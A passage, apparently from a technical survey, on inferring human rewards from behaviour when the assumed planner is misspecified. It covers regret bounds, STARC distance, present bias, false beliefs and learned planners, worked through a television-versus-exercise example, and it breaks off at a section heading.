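Suppose someone regularly chooses among three restaurants, which give rewards of 3, 2 and 1. Only the differences between rewards affect behaviour, so the first step changes these to 1, 0 and −1, and the second step changes them to 0.71, 0 and −0.71. Rewards of 30, 20 and 10 lead to the same three numbers, so their distance from the original is 0. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 lead to the opposite numbers, and their distance is 1. Rewards of 3, 1 and 2 are at a distance of 0.5. They rank the same restaurant first but reverse the other two, so following them would lead to the worse choice if the best restaurant closed.

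In general, the distance is 0 only if two rewards rank all policies alike, and 1 only if they rank them in opposite orders. A reward that is indifferent between all policies is at a distance of 0.5 from any other. (Skalse and Abate also put unrelated rewards at about 0.5, but by their formula two rewards at right angles are about 0.71 apart.)

The main argument for STARC is its connection to regret. Suppose a helper switches from policy π₁ to π₂ because the inferred reward R̂ ranks π₂ at least as high. The loss by the true reward R is then at most

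U × (best value − worst value) × d(R, R̂)

where the values are those that policies can achieve under R, and U is a constant. A similar lower bound shows that if the distance is large, some switch that R̂ approves of will lose a lot. Any other distance with both properties agrees with STARC to within constant factors. EPIC, an older and more widely used distance, lacks them. Redistribution alone can move two rewards almost to the maximum EPIC distance without affecting the value of any policy.

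The television example has only one choice between two activities, so a reward can rank either one higher or rank them equally. The true reward ranks exercise higher and the inferred reward ranks television higher, so the distance between them is 1.

### Small errors with large effects

For the Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy planners, Skalse and Abate describe exactly which errors are tolerable. The inferred reward is always within a distance ε of the true one if and only if

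p(R) = p₀(t(R))

for some function t that never moves a reward further than ε. The person must therefore behave like someone who follows the assumed planner but has a slightly different reward.

In the television example, present bias has this form, but t moves the reward too far. The person weights delayed rewards by 0.25 and 0.225, which are each 28% of the ordinary weights, 0.9 and 0.81. The person therefore acts like someone with ordinary discounting who gets only 28% as much from anything delayed. This reverses the preference between television and exercise.

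An assumed planner can lead the observer to a very wrong reward even if it always predicts nearly the right policy. Skalse and Abate prove that this can happen with any planner that responds continuously to the reward, as both standard noisy planners do. This is because people with opposite but very weak preferences behave almost identically. One might choose television 50.1% of the time and the other 49.9%. If the assumed planner is off by 0.2 percentage points, the observer can mistake one person for the other, even though their rewards are at a distance of 1.

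The observer would have to assume that the part of the reward that drives choices is not tiny. Requiring the whole reward to have a certain size does not help, because most of that size could come from shaping, which has no effect on behaviour.

If the person chooses television 50.1% of the time because they hardly care, a helper who gets the preference backwards will do them almost no harm. The error is still the largest possible under STARC, which measures losses relative to what is at stake. But the error would be serious if the choices were close to even for some other reason. For example, patients who don't understand two treatments might choose each almost equally often, although one is much more likely to save their lives.

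The results for discounting are harder to dismiss. However close the assumed discount factor is to the true one, the inferred reward can be at a distance of 0.5 or more from the true reward for some true rewards. Suppose the person discounts at γ₂, the observer assumes γ₁, and we judge the outcome using a third factor, γ₃, which may equal either. Since γ₁ and γ₂ differ, γ₃ must differ from at least one of them.

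If γ₃ differs from γ₂, Skalse and Abate can construct a reward R† such that people with rewards R† and −R† behave identically, even though the two rewards rank policies in opposite orders under γ₃. The observer must therefore draw the same conclusion about both people. Their rewards are a distance of 1 apart, so any single answer is at least 0.5 from one of them. If γ₃ differs from γ₁, the observer's own planner produces the same behavior for some reward R† and its negative, so inference with that planner would be unreliable even if the planner were correct.

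The same argument applies to transition probabilities, and Skalse and Abate illustrate it with a slippery floor. Suppose two people wrongly believe that a floor is slippery, so that a step to the right is equally likely to take them straight right, up and right, or down and right. One gets a reward of 1 from each of these moves. The other gets −1 from moving straight right and 2 from either diagonal. Both expect an average reward of 1 from stepping right, so both do it. An observer who assumes they know the floor isn't slippery will infer that both like moving straight right, which is the opposite of what the second person wants. Real people would soon notice that they never slip, but many false beliefs are harder to correct.

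### A bound for simpler problems

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. Their observer describes the reward by parameters θ and picks the values that make the recorded actions most probable. They measure the planner's error in each state by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true policy π and the policy π̃ that the assumed planner would produce from the true reward:

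KL = Σ π(a | s) log [π(a | s) / π̃(a | s)]

The divergence is zero if the policies are the same, and grows as π̃ gives less probability to what the person really does.

A small error in the assumed planner can cause a large error in the inferred reward parameters θ. When actions are continuous, for any recorded behaviour and any assumed planner, there is a true planner arbitrarily close to the assumed one whose most likely actions are the recorded ones, yet inferring θ with the assumed planner gives a squared error of more than half the largest possible. If θ can be arbitrarily large, so can the error.

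Hong and colleagues' example can be pictured as someone setting a dial between 0 and 1. High settings are better if θ is near 1, and low settings are better if it is near 0. The only recorded setting is 1, so the observer infers that θ is near 1. But the person may prefer low settings and have a bias that makes settings in a tiny range around 1 a billion times as likely as they would otherwise be. If the range is narrow enough, this bias hardly changes the overall policy. They point out that the bias has to fall exactly on the recorded actions, which would be an extraordinary coincidence.

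Their positive result rules out such cases with two assumptions. The data must single out one value of θ, and the policies must be strongly log-concave. This means that if we plot the logarithm of any action's probability against θ, the curve bends downwards everywhere at a rate of at least some positive constant c. The likelihood then has a single, well-defined peak. Under these assumptions,

average of ‖θ̂ − θ‖² ≤ (2/c) × (average KL)

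where θ̂ is the observer's estimate, the average on the left is over possible records of behaviour and the one on the right is over the states the person visits.

With unlimited data, there is a short argument for this bound. No fit to the behaviour is better than that of the true planner with the true θ. The assumed planner with the true θ fits worse by exactly the average KL, so moving from θ to the observer's estimate θ̂ can improve the fit by at most the KL. The assumed planner's fit peaks at θ̂ and curves downwards at a rate of at least c, so if the true θ is a distance d from θ̂, it fits worse by at least (c/2)d². Therefore (c/2)d² is at most the KL. (Hong and colleagues assume log-concavity for both planners, but this argument needs it only for the assumed one.) Because the bound is on the squared error, the observer must reduce the divergence to a quarter to halve the bound on the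 error.

We can apply the bound to the television example if the observer already knows that y = 2 and that x is between 0 and 3. With the true x of 1.5, the Boltzmann planner predicts television on 43% of evenings instead of 73%, a divergence of 0.19. The constant c is about 0.12, so x̂ can be off by at most 1.8. The observer infers x = 2.8, which is off by 1.3. If the person had a milder bias, with a weight of 0.8 instead of 0.25 on a reward one step away, the observer would infer x = 1.7 and correctly recommend exercise. In this version of the problem, an assumed planner closer to the person's real one does lead to a more accurate inferred reward.

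### Why the two conclusions differ

If the observer doesn't know y, the bound no longer applies. Every reward on the line x − 0.9y = 1 fits equally well, so the likelihood is flat along the line and c is zero. Skalse and Abate's worst cases come from directions like this one, in which the reward can change without affecting behaviour. Hong and colleagues assume that no such directions exist, because they consider identifiability a separate question from misspecification.

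In practice, it is hard to separate the effects of assuming the wrong planner from the ambiguity that remains even with the right one. A noisy person's policy leaves one number undetermined for every state unless the observer restricts the possible rewards or sees the person act in other environments, and most of the error from a wrong planner can lie in those numbers. Skalse and Abate object that real data rarely single out one reward, and that Hong and colleagues don't show that log-concavity usually holds. They also object to measuring errors in the inferred reward by ordinary distance, which may be a poor guide to what happens when someone acts on that reward.

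Hong and colleagues acknowledge these limitations and describe a three-by-three grid in which the best move from the centre is up if θ is below 4 or above 6, but not if it is in between. Seeing the person go up supports two separate ranges of θ, so the likelihood has no single peak.

They also bound the divergence that a wrong discount factor can cause, when the person discounts at γ and the observer assumes γ̂:

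average KL ≤ 2 |A| R_max |γ̂ − γ| / [(1 − γ̂)(1 − γ)]

Here |A| is the number of actions and R_max is the largest possible reward. The bound limits the size of the rewards, and connecting it to the inferred θ again requires data that single out one value, so it need not contradict the theorem that no error in the discount factor is small enough to be safe. The bound is also too large to be of much use. With two actions, rewards of at most 2 and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.8, it is 40, whereas the strong bias in the television example produced a divergence of 0.19.

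The encouraging theorem seems most relevant to narrow tasks where a few parameters describe the reward, such as estimating how much a commuter minds waiting. Learning everything a person values requires inferring far more parameters, and there is no good reason to think that behaviour determines them all.

### Experiments with biased demonstrators

Hong and colleagues also simulated a person moving through three 8-by-4 grids. The person could head for a goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1, and could get trapped in lava. Moves went astray 30% of the time. The observer knew everything except the goal's value and chose among 64 possible values between 1 and 4.

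Some simulated people underestimated the chance of going astray and so headed for the goal too readily. Others undervalued the future and stopped too readily at the waypoint. In all three grids, the error in the inferred value tended to grow with the divergence between the planners, but less than proportionally, and small divergences led to small errors.

The same pattern appeared in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires engines to land a spacecraft on a pad. The observer had to use 10,000 observations to infer which of 32 possible horizontal positions the pad occupied. The simulated pilots either misjudged the engines' power or had not finished learning to fly.

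Ten people then played a version of the game with simpler controls. They tended not to allow properly for gravity and often crashed before moving far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a model to imitate the players' pooled behaviour and treated it as the true policy. They built the observer's planner by mixing this model with a near-optimal pilot in various proportions. The inferred position became more accurate as the share of human behaviour in the mixture rose.

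These results are encouraging, but the observer's assumed planner moved directly towards the true one. Psychologists are more likely to correct one bias at a time, and if two biases partly cancel out, correcting only one can make the inference worse. The observer also had only one number to infer in every experiment.

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) gave the observer more to infer and found much more harm. They generated 20 random decision problems, each with 10 states and two actions. Three states had unknown rewards with four possible values each, for 64 combinations. The simulated people had biases such as short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control, but the observer assumed they were Boltzmann-rational with β = 10.

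Chan and colleagues scored the observer by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true reward, so lower scores are better. An observer who ignored the behaviour and considered all 64 combinations equally likely would score 4.16, while one who became confident of a wrong answer and gave the true one a probability of 1 in 1,000 would score 6.9. Chan and colleagues found that assuming Boltzmann rationality could be worse than making no inference at all.

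In one grid example, a short-sighted person walks to a small nearby reward because a larger one is too far away for them to take into account. The observer assumes the person considered both, and concludes that the nearby reward is almost as valuable as the distant one.

Biased behaviour can be informative when the observer knows the planner, so a lack of information does not explain the poor results. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, Chan and colleagues gave the observer the correct planner. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic similarly under every reward, and the observer's log loss was 1.383, hardly better than the 1.386 for guessing. When the driver planned only three steps ahead, the log loss fell to 0.690. The short-sighted driver would go off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, so the observer could tell which drivers cared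 that much.

The observer did not always need to know the exact planner. Assuming the right kind of bias but the wrong strength often gave much better results than assuming Boltzmann rationality, and so did mistaking one kind of short-sightedness for another. These experiments used simulated people because scoring the inference requires knowing the true reward, so we can't conclude from them how many biases an observer of real people would have to include.

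### Options the person never considered

The assumed planner can also be based on the wrong set of options. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one they notice, though a cheaper packet with more peanuts is on the same shelf. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that they like flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

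Freedman and colleagues classify errors in the robot's list of the person's options by whether the list omits some of those options, adds extra ones, or does both, and by whether the best option across both lists was available to the person. They simulated each kind of error with 24 pairs of lists across four grids, and measured regret relative to what the robot would have achieved with the correct list.

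The median regret was zero for every kind of error, so the robot often ended up with a policy as good as it would have had without the error. In the worst kind, the lists overlapped and only the robot considered the best option. The highest regret for this kind was about ten times the highest for kinds that differed from it in only one respect. In the most extreme cases, the robot infers that the person rejected the option they would have liked most, so it updates towards the opposite of the true reward.

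Some errors about which options a person considered do no harm on average. If the person would choose the same thing from either of two lists of options, and the robot is as likely to mistake the first list for the second as the second for the first, its expected regret is zero, because whenever one mistake hurts its performance, the reverse mistake helps by the same amount. But errors about people probably aren't so symmetrical, because an observer with a complete record of what was on a shelf will more often overestimate what the shopper noticed than underestimate it.

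A fifth grid shows how an ordinary bias can cause this problem. The simulated person thought that a route had to end at the "goal", so they took a long one through lava. Another route avoided the lava by never going to the goal, and the robot assumed that the person had considered and rejected it. The robot's inferred probabilities for the reward were very inaccurate, and its regret was 0.666.

### Whether a preference for simple rewards helps

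Skalse and Abate's negative results depend on allowing every possible reward. An observer with a simplicity prior effectively considers a smaller set of rewards, which may exclude some of the worst cases.

They show that restricting the rewards usually makes little difference to which errors a planner tolerates. The true planner still has to act, for every reward in the smaller set, like one that the assumed planner would tolerate in general. But a restriction can remove the counterexamples. For instance, if every action has a predictable result and the person cares about a single event, such as reaching an exit, a wrong discount factor doesn't change which route is best. (Skalse and Abate don't mention the condition about predictable results, but it is necessary. A patient person would prefer a certain exit in five steps to a 90% chance of one in a single step, and an impatient person would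 not.)

This result has a probabilistic version. Suppose the true reward has a 95% chance of being simple, the observer always picks a simple reward if one fits, and the error in the assumed planner is harmless for all simple rewards. The observer's answer then has at least a 95% chance of being equivalent to the true reward. A simplicity prior can therefore help, but only if people's wants are simple and the planner's error is harmless for simple wants. The observer can't establish either condition by choosing the simplest reward that fits.

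Both conditions hold in a version of the television example where people care about television or exercise, but never both, so either x or y is zero. Present bias can then make a preference look weaker but can't reverse it. Someone who only likes exercise will still choose it more often than not, and a Boltzmann observer who considers only such rewards will always recommend the right activity.

The person in the example cares about both, and no prior over rewards will correct the observer's mistake. Every reward on the line x − 0.9y = 1, including the one that an L1 penalty selects, makes television the better choice. Even an observer that started with a strong belief that exercise is better would soon change its mind, because it would interpret the evidence using the fixed planner. Among the rewards that don't favour television, the best fit is a tie, which predicts television on half of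 all evenings. If the observer initially thought a tie was a million times as probable as a reward on the line, the two would become equally probable after only about 125 evenings.

Delaying the reward for exercise by one more step removes the remaining ambiguity without correcting the mistake. The observer then infers the single answer calculated earlier, x = 1.5 and y = 0.56, which leaves no alternatives for a prior to rank. The inferred y is 28% of the true value of 2 because the observer has attributed all of the person's present bias to a lack of interest in exercise. A helper who acted on this reward would turn on the television every evening. Measured by the person's real reward, that loses 0.3 an evening, compared with an average loss of 0.22 without help.

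## Planners with biases, and planners learned from data

An observer who had allowed for present bias might not have turned on the television every evening. Allowing for every possible bias would not have helped, because every reward function would then fit every policy. The observer can instead let the data choose from a limited family of planners, or learn the planner from tasks in which the person's reward is already known. Both approaches are still uncommon. In their August 2026 survey, Rawat and Rust describe both economists and machine learning researchers as assuming that people maximise expected reward, given their beliefs.

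### A short list of biases

Evans and colleagues built a family of planners with two common failings, false beliefs about the world and inconsistency over time. Each simulated person has a reward function, beliefs, a noise constant β and a constant k that sets how steeply they discount future rewards. A reward d steps away gets a weight of 1/(1 + kd). At k = 1, a reward one step away gets half its full weight, and a reward two steps away gets a third.

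From d steps beforehand, the person values an action at

Q_d(s, a) = R(s, a) / (1 + kd) + (expected Q_{d+1} of their next action)

and they choose with probability proportional to exp(β Q₀(s, a)). To use this formula, they have to predict their own next action. A naive person expects to choose it using today's weights. A sophisticated person knows that the next step will be the present by then, and that its rewards will have full weight.

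In an example from Evans and colleagues, Alice, a naive planner, sets out for a vegetarian café but passes a doughnut shop on the way and goes in. Beth, a sophisticated planner, has similar tastes but takes a longer route that avoids the shop. An observer who sees only their routes starts with uniform priors over rewards, beliefs, discounting and noise, and works out the probability of each combination.

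If Alice is naive, the observer can use her lapse to limit her reward from both sides. She must like the café more than doughnuts, or she wouldn't have set out for it, but not much more, or she wouldn't have given in. Beth's route is more ambiguous because it also passes a noodle shop that has closed. She may have been avoiding doughnuts, or she may have wanted noodles and not known about the closure.

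In a third example, someone eats doughnuts twice and goes to the café once, taking Beth's detour to get there. A model without time inconsistency treats the café visit as noise and infers that the person prefers doughnuts. Evans and colleagues' model gives a 59% probability that the person prefers the café.

They then asked people to interpret the same behaviour. In one experiment, 120 people were told that the walker knew all the restaurants and had gone to the café before. These participants gave the highest ratings to explanations in which Alice gave in to temptation and Beth avoided it. In another experiment, without that background, 31 people wrote explanations for Alice's route and 40 wrote explanations for Beth's. The three most plausible kinds of explanation were the same in the model's results and the people's, and false beliefs and simple preferences ranked above temptation in both.

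The last experiment is less convincing. Of 50 people who saw the three meals, 54% thought the walker preferred the café. Evans and colleagues compare this with the model's 59%. They give a margin of 7 percentage points, but the usual 95% margin for 50 people is about 14. With either margin, the result is compatible with an even split.

Agreement with human judges also can't show that the inferred reward is correct, since Alice and Beth are invented and have no real preferences to check it against. It shows that the model makes some of the assumptions that people make about each other. Evans and colleagues call for a better standard. Their method also assumes that the person's real planner is on its list. If it isn't, the observer may mistake the person's bias for a listed one.

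### What a present-biased person's choices reveal

Skalse and Abate asked how much an observer with unlimited data and the right planner could learn about such people. In their example, joining a gym gives a reward of −1, exercising one step later gives −16, and the benefit a step after that gives 30. With weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3 on the three steps, the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so joining seems worthwhile. Once the person has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so they would rather go home.

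A naive person pays for the membership and never uses it, while a sophisticated person foresees this and never joins. Skalse and Abate also describe a resolute person, who joins and sticks to the original plan. Strotz showed in 1955 that only exponential discounting, which uses a constant rate, always avoids such reversals.

Skalse and Abate add Boltzmann noise to these planners and study tasks that end within a fixed number of steps. For naive and sophisticated people, the policy determines how much better one action is than another under the person's own weights, but leaves one number free in each state. This closely resembles potential shaping, but no simple formula gives the alternative rewards, and the observer has to compute them backwards from the end of the task. Skalse and Abate leave open the exact ambiguity for resolute people.

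This kind of ambiguity doesn't affect which policies are best if the person uses ordinary discounting, but it does if the person is present-biased and we judge the policies by ordinary discounting. Skalse and Abate prove that whenever the person's weight on the next step differs from the ordinary discount factor, every reward has an alternative that leads to the same behaviour but has different optimal policies. The result holds as long as some choice affects which state comes next.

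In the television example, the person multiplies a reward one step away by 0.25. An observer who knows this will use the correct constraint:

x − 0.25y = 1

The true rewards, x = 1.5 and y = 2, satisfy it, but so do x = 1 and y = 0. With ordinary discounting at 0.9, exercise is the better choice only if y is above 1.54. The observer therefore can't tell which activity is better for the person, though this uncertainty is better than confidence in the wrong answer.

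An observer who knows that the weight is 0.25 can find x and y by also using the earlier experiment, in which exercise pays off immediately. In that experiment the person watches television 38% of the time, which gives x − y = −0.5. Together, the two equations give y = 2 and x = 1.5. If the weight is an unknown b, the first equation becomes x − by = 1, and there are three unknowns but only two equations.

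### Mistaken beliefs about what actions do

People can also choose badly because they are wrong about the effects of their actions. Suppose someone discounts at 0.9 but believes that exercise has only a 28% chance of doing any good. They value it at 0.9 × 0.28 × y, or about 0.25y. If the benefit comes one step later, they value it at about 0.225y. These are the same weights as the present-biased person's, so varying the delay can't distinguish a false belief from present bias.

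Both explanations infer the same reward, but the mistaken person needs better information, while the present-biased person may need a friend who will push them to go to the gym. Making the benefit immediate would show which explanation is right, because the mistaken person would still doubt that exercise works and would still watch television 72% of the time.

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, developed a method for people with such false beliefs. It infers what a person thinks each action will do from their behaviour in tasks with known rewards. If someone is trying to land a spacecraft and repeatedly fires the engine too late, the observer can conclude that they misjudge the engine rather than that they want to crash. The observer can then use the inferred beliefs to interpret the same person's behaviour when the goal is unknown. The tennis study that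 Rawat and Rust describe relied on the same idea.

*What Is It You Really Want of Me?* (Gong and Zhang, 2020) considers people who have mistaken beliefs about a robot. Someone who wrongly thinks a robot will spill coffee if it moves quickly may criticise it for taking the fastest route. If the robot assumes the person's beliefs about it are correct, it will infer that they dislike that route.

### Uneven noise and lasting habits

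*Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) keeps Boltzmann rationality but lets the noise vary by state. It replaces the constant β with a function β(s), so that a person can be more careful at work than at home. The log-odds of two actions are then β(s) times the difference in their long-run values, so a strong tendency towards one action could mean that the choice matters a lot or that the person was paying attention. The observer needs some other restriction on β(s) to tell which.

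Boltzmann rationality also treats each mistake as independent of the others. Suppose a person takes the slower of two routes to work ten days in a row. If they have an independent 27% chance of doing so each day, the probability of this record is about two in a million. But if 27% of people always take the slower route, the record is unsurprising, and after a few days the observer should expect it to continue.

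Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, modelled people's repeated mistakes by putting a probability distribution on whole policies, with better policies more probable. The observer starts with this distribution and updates it while watching a single episode, so it comes to treat a repeated mistake as a habit. Laidlaw and Dragan found that their model predicted people's behaviour and supported collaboration with them as well as models trained by imitation, while using far less data. These results are about prediction and collaboration, and don't show that the model would recover an unknown reward.

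### Demonstrators who are still learning

A person's planner may also improve while the observer watches. Someone new to a film service may try several genres before discovering they like thrillers best. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) gives guarantees for an observer who sees such a person's choices but not the rewards the person receives.

One version assumes a no-regret learner, whose average loss per step, compared with the best fixed policy, shrinks to zero over time. When there is only one state, the observer can treat the learner's latest choice as the best one and copy it. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the observer then loses at most 1 more in total than the learner's regret bound. With several states, the observer copies the learner's latest choice in each state, and the extra loss is at most the number of states.

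However, the observer can't learn the rest of the reward function this way. Suppose the learner watches a thriller every evening. They may dislike everything else, or they may like all films equally, and they have no regret in either case. Any guess the observer makes will be wrong by a fixed amount every evening in at least one of these cases. The total error therefore grows in proportion to time, and more data will not reduce the average error.

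The other version assumes a Boltzmann-rational learner who acts on an estimate of the reward that gradually approaches the truth. Because the learner keeps trying inferior actions, the learner's choice frequencies contain information about every action. To estimate the rewards, the observer takes the logarithm of each action's frequency so far, divides it by β and fixes the average reward by convention.

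For example, suppose thrillers are worth 1 more than romances, and β = 1. The person chooses between them at random for the first 100 evenings, then learns their tastes and picks thrillers 73% of the time. On average, the observer would estimate the difference at about 0.47 after 200 evenings, 0.89 after 1,000 and 0.99 after 10,000. The estimate approaches 1 because the evenings of random choice make up a shrinking share of the record.

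The theorem shows that if the learner's total error grows no faster than the square root of time, the observer's total error grows only slightly faster than that, so the observer's average error tends to zero. With several states, the result concerns long-run values and gives less weight to states the learner seldom visits. The bound becomes weak if the learner rarely chooses some action, because it divides by the smallest choice probability. A similar guarantee for the difference between the inferred and true Boltzmann policies is still a conjecture.

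This work has no experiments, and its guarantees depend on the learner eventually getting things right. A viewer who sees one dull documentary and never tries another may keep a false estimate of documentaries forever. Present bias may also survive any amount of experience. The paper acknowledges that the Boltzmann learner must end up with perfect estimates, which people with limited time and attention seldom do.

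### Learning the planner with a neural network

Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) point out in *Supervised Reward Inference* that people show many biases at once, including some that nobody has modelled yet. Modelling biases one at a time may therefore never be enough. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the whole planner from data instead.

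They used a value iteration network, a neural network whose structure imitates the repeated calculations a computer uses to find the best policy. It takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy. Because the network is differentiable, the observer can calculate how a small change in the network or the reward would change the predicted behaviour. The observer can hold the reward fixed and adjust the network until its policy matches the demonstrator's behaviour, or hold the network fixed and adjust the reward.

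Shah and colleagues tried two versions. Both assume that a person plans in the same way in similar environments.

- In the version with known rewards, the network learns from 7,000 tasks in which the observer knows the demonstrator's reward. The observer then uses it to infer rewards in another 1,000.
- In the version without known rewards, the observer assumes that the demonstrator is close to optimal. The network first learns to imitate a simulated optimal agent on 7,000 tasks. The observer then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit 8,000 tasks performed by the real demonstrator.

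The tasks used 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. The demonstrators were optimal, naive, sophisticated, short-sighted, overconfident about where their moves would take them, or underconfident. Each had a noise-free and a noisy version, making 12 in all. Shah and colleagues scored each inferred reward by planning optimally for it and measuring what fraction of the maximum true reward the plan earned.

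| Demonstrator | Optimality assumed | Boltzmann rationality assumed | Planner learned with known rewards | Planner learned from a near-optimal start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87% | 74% | 87% | 89% |
| Naive | 86% | 74% | 91% | 88% |
| Boltzmann-rational | 9% | 91% | 91% | 91% |
| Naive, with noise | 53% | 77% | 99% | 76% |
| Average of all 12 | 67% | 80% | 90% | 86% |

All four methods used the same kind of network, so the differences come from what it learned to imitate. Learning the planner was better on average than either fixed assumption, but usually not by much. Noise-free biases did little harm to an observer who assumed optimality, probably because the demonstrator still ended up at the best square, and locating that square is enough for a high score. The version with known rewards wasn't always the better of the two, and Shah and colleagues suggest this is because it didn't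 start near optimality, which was a good assumption for most of these demonstrators.

The network's approximate planning also substantially reduced performance. For an optimal demonstrator, an exact planner earned 98%, about ten points more than either learned planner. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss was much larger than the benefit of learning biases, but their full results are more mixed. Averaged over the six noise-free demonstrators, the exact planner earned 96% and the one learned with known rewards earned 87%. With noise, the exact planner's average fell to 48% and the learned planner's rose to 92%. The exact planner modeled choices as optimal, so a fairer comparison would have used an exact planner that allowed for noise, but they did not report one.

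When the researchers left out the near-optimal start and adjusted the planner and the rewards together from scratch, the inferred rewards earned only 2.6%. Yet this version was the best at predicting behaviour. After they moved the walls, it predicted 72% of an optimal demonstrator's actions, against 64% for the version with the near-optimal start. The planner and the reward had evidently adapted to each other, and the reward was useless with a different planner. This is the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann described, occurring in an actual learning system.

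### Learning the reward directly

Schwarzer and colleagues dispensed with the planner. Given enough examples of behaviour labelled with the reward behind it, they argued, one can train a network to go straight from behaviour to reward, as one might train it to recognise objects in photographs. One part of the network, f, condenses a set of demonstrations into a description of the task. Another part, g, uses that description to predict the reward of any state s. Training makes the average of

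[g(s, f(demonstrations)) − R(s)]²

as small as possible over the labelled examples. The labelled states can be anywhere, including places that the demonstrator never visited.

If the network is trained to minimise squared error, its best prediction is the average of the rewards that could explain the behaviour, weighted by how often each occurs with that behaviour in the training data. For example, if 70% of the daily smokers in the data wish to quit, the prediction for a new daily smoker will be closer to the reward of someone who wishes to quit. The labelled examples replace both the assumed planner and the prior over rewards.

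Schwarzer and colleagues prove that as the amount of data grows, the inferred reward converges to this average, and that acting on it earns the highest expected reward possible given the demonstrations. The proof assumes that training finds the best network, that the network can represent the right answer, and that the labelled states cover the whole state space. Most importantly, the new behaviour must come from the same distribution as the training examples. The person can be irrational in any way, provided the training data contain the same irrationality.

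They tested the method on a simulated robot arm, using 1,280 training tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 labelled states. A score of 1 means that the arm (or the object it had to move) reached the goal, and 0 means that it got no closer. In one test, the robot had to pick up and place an object, but the demonstrator only reached towards the goal without touching the object. A robot trained on the inferred reward scored 0.82, compared with 0.90 for one trained on the true reward. Standard imitation methods scored 0 or less.

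The method also worked well when demonstrators consistently reached for the wrong place, as long as the observer could infer the right place from each wrong one. Random errors reduced performance more because they destroyed information about the goal.

This method needs a lot of labelled data. When demonstrators circled around a wrong position, it scored 0.93 on a simple reaching task and 0.78 on picking and placing. With only 80 training tasks and 100 labelled states in each, the scores fell to 0.50 and 0.02. Most failures occurred where labels were missing. The network sometimes gave high rewards to states unlike any it had trained on, and the robot learned to go to them.

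Schwarzer and colleagues also tested a version of their method that takes the demonstrator's full policy as input, using Shah and colleagues' grids. It scored close to the maximum for every demonstrator and always matched or beat the planner learned with known rewards. This suggests that the disappointing 2019 results were mainly due to the difficulty of learning a planner and then inverting it, and that the labelled data already contained enough information.

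The labels in both experiments came from simulators, where the reward is part of the program. Nobody has such labels for most of what people want. Schwarzer and colleagues mention estimating them from stated preferences or facial expressions, but those estimates would also need a planner, since someone has to specify how a smile relates to reward.

### What happens to the false explanations

The approaches differ in how they handle the degenerate pairs, which copy the policy into the planner or the reward, and the negated pair, which reverses what the person wants.

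| Extra assumption | Effect on the degenerate and negated pairs |
|---|---|
| The planner is on a list of known biases | The observer excludes them by leaving them off the list |
| The person learns to choose well | The negated pair fails if the choice matters, but a no-regret learner could still have a reward of zero |
| The planner is close to optimal | They fit as well as before, but the search starts far away from them |
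| The observer knows the reward in some tasks | They fail in those tasks, given enough variety |
| New behaviour resembles the labelled examples | The labels that exclude them in training also count against them in new cases |

Of the items here, only known rewards provide direct evidence about the planner. Suppose we pay someone to win a game, and we are sure they care about the money. If they play to win, they aren't using a planner that picks the worst action. They might still be following a routine that has nothing to do with the payment, so we also pay them to lose. If they now play to lose, we can rule out the indifferent planner, which ignores the reward. We can rule out the greedy planner once they give up an immediate gain for a better position later.

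These tests do not by themselves show how the person plans in other tasks. A planner could maximise the reward in every task where the observer knows it and minimise the reward everywhere else. By the earlier counting argument, seeing the person act on k of the N possible rewards in a given environment reduces the M^N possible planners to M^(N−k). For each of the other rewards, the remaining planners are still split equally among all the possible policies.

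A preference for simplicity is more useful here than it was for planner-reward pairs. A planner that always maximises takes a shorter program than one that switches to minimising whenever the observer doesn't know the reward, and the tasks with known rewards already rule out the planner that always minimises. But the preference can also mislead, because people plan differently in different parts of life. Shah and colleagues admit that it is a strong assumption that biases stay the same across tasks, and that people probably have special rules of thumb for particular kinds of task.

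The person in the television example might be impatient about exercise but fairly patient about money. Suppose the observer offers payments of known value and finds that the person multiplies a payment one step away by 0.8. The observer then assumes that b is also 0.8 for exercise, and solves the two equations from before:

x − 0.8y = 1

x − y = −0.5

The solution is x = 7 and y = 7.5. With ordinary discounting, exercise is worth 6.75 and television is worth 7, so the observer again recommends television. The observer's mistake was to take a planner it had measured correctly in one part of the person's life and use it in another.

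## How the assumptions can be tested

If an observer watches a person in only one environment and allows any reward function, the standard noisy planners always fit the person's behaviour perfectly, so the fit can't show whether the assumed planner is right.

### Why a good fit proves nothing

Let π be any policy that gives every action some probability. Maximum causal entropy with α = 1 fits it, because the reward log π(a | s) produces exactly that policy. For Boltzmann rationality, define

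Q(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s)

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × (expected value of the highest Q in the next state)

The second line rearranges the ordinary Bellman equation, which has only one solution, so Q is the optimal long-run value function for the reward R. A Boltzmann-rational agent with this reward chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)), and that probability is π(a | s). Skalse and Abate mention in a footnote both that every such policy is the softmax of some Q and that every Q comes from some reward.

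The observer could therefore fit either planner perfectly to a present-biased person, or to someone who chooses each evening's activity by horoscope. Only an action with a probability of exactly zero would contradict these planners, and no finite record can establish that a probability is exactly zero. The optimal planner can't be rejected either if it may break ties in any way, because every policy is optimal when the reward is always zero.

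Observers usually restrict the reward, for example to a weighted sum of a few features. This makes a bad fit possible, but a bad fit only shows that the features and the planner can't both be right. To test the planner itself, the observer has to hold something else constant.

### One reward in several environments

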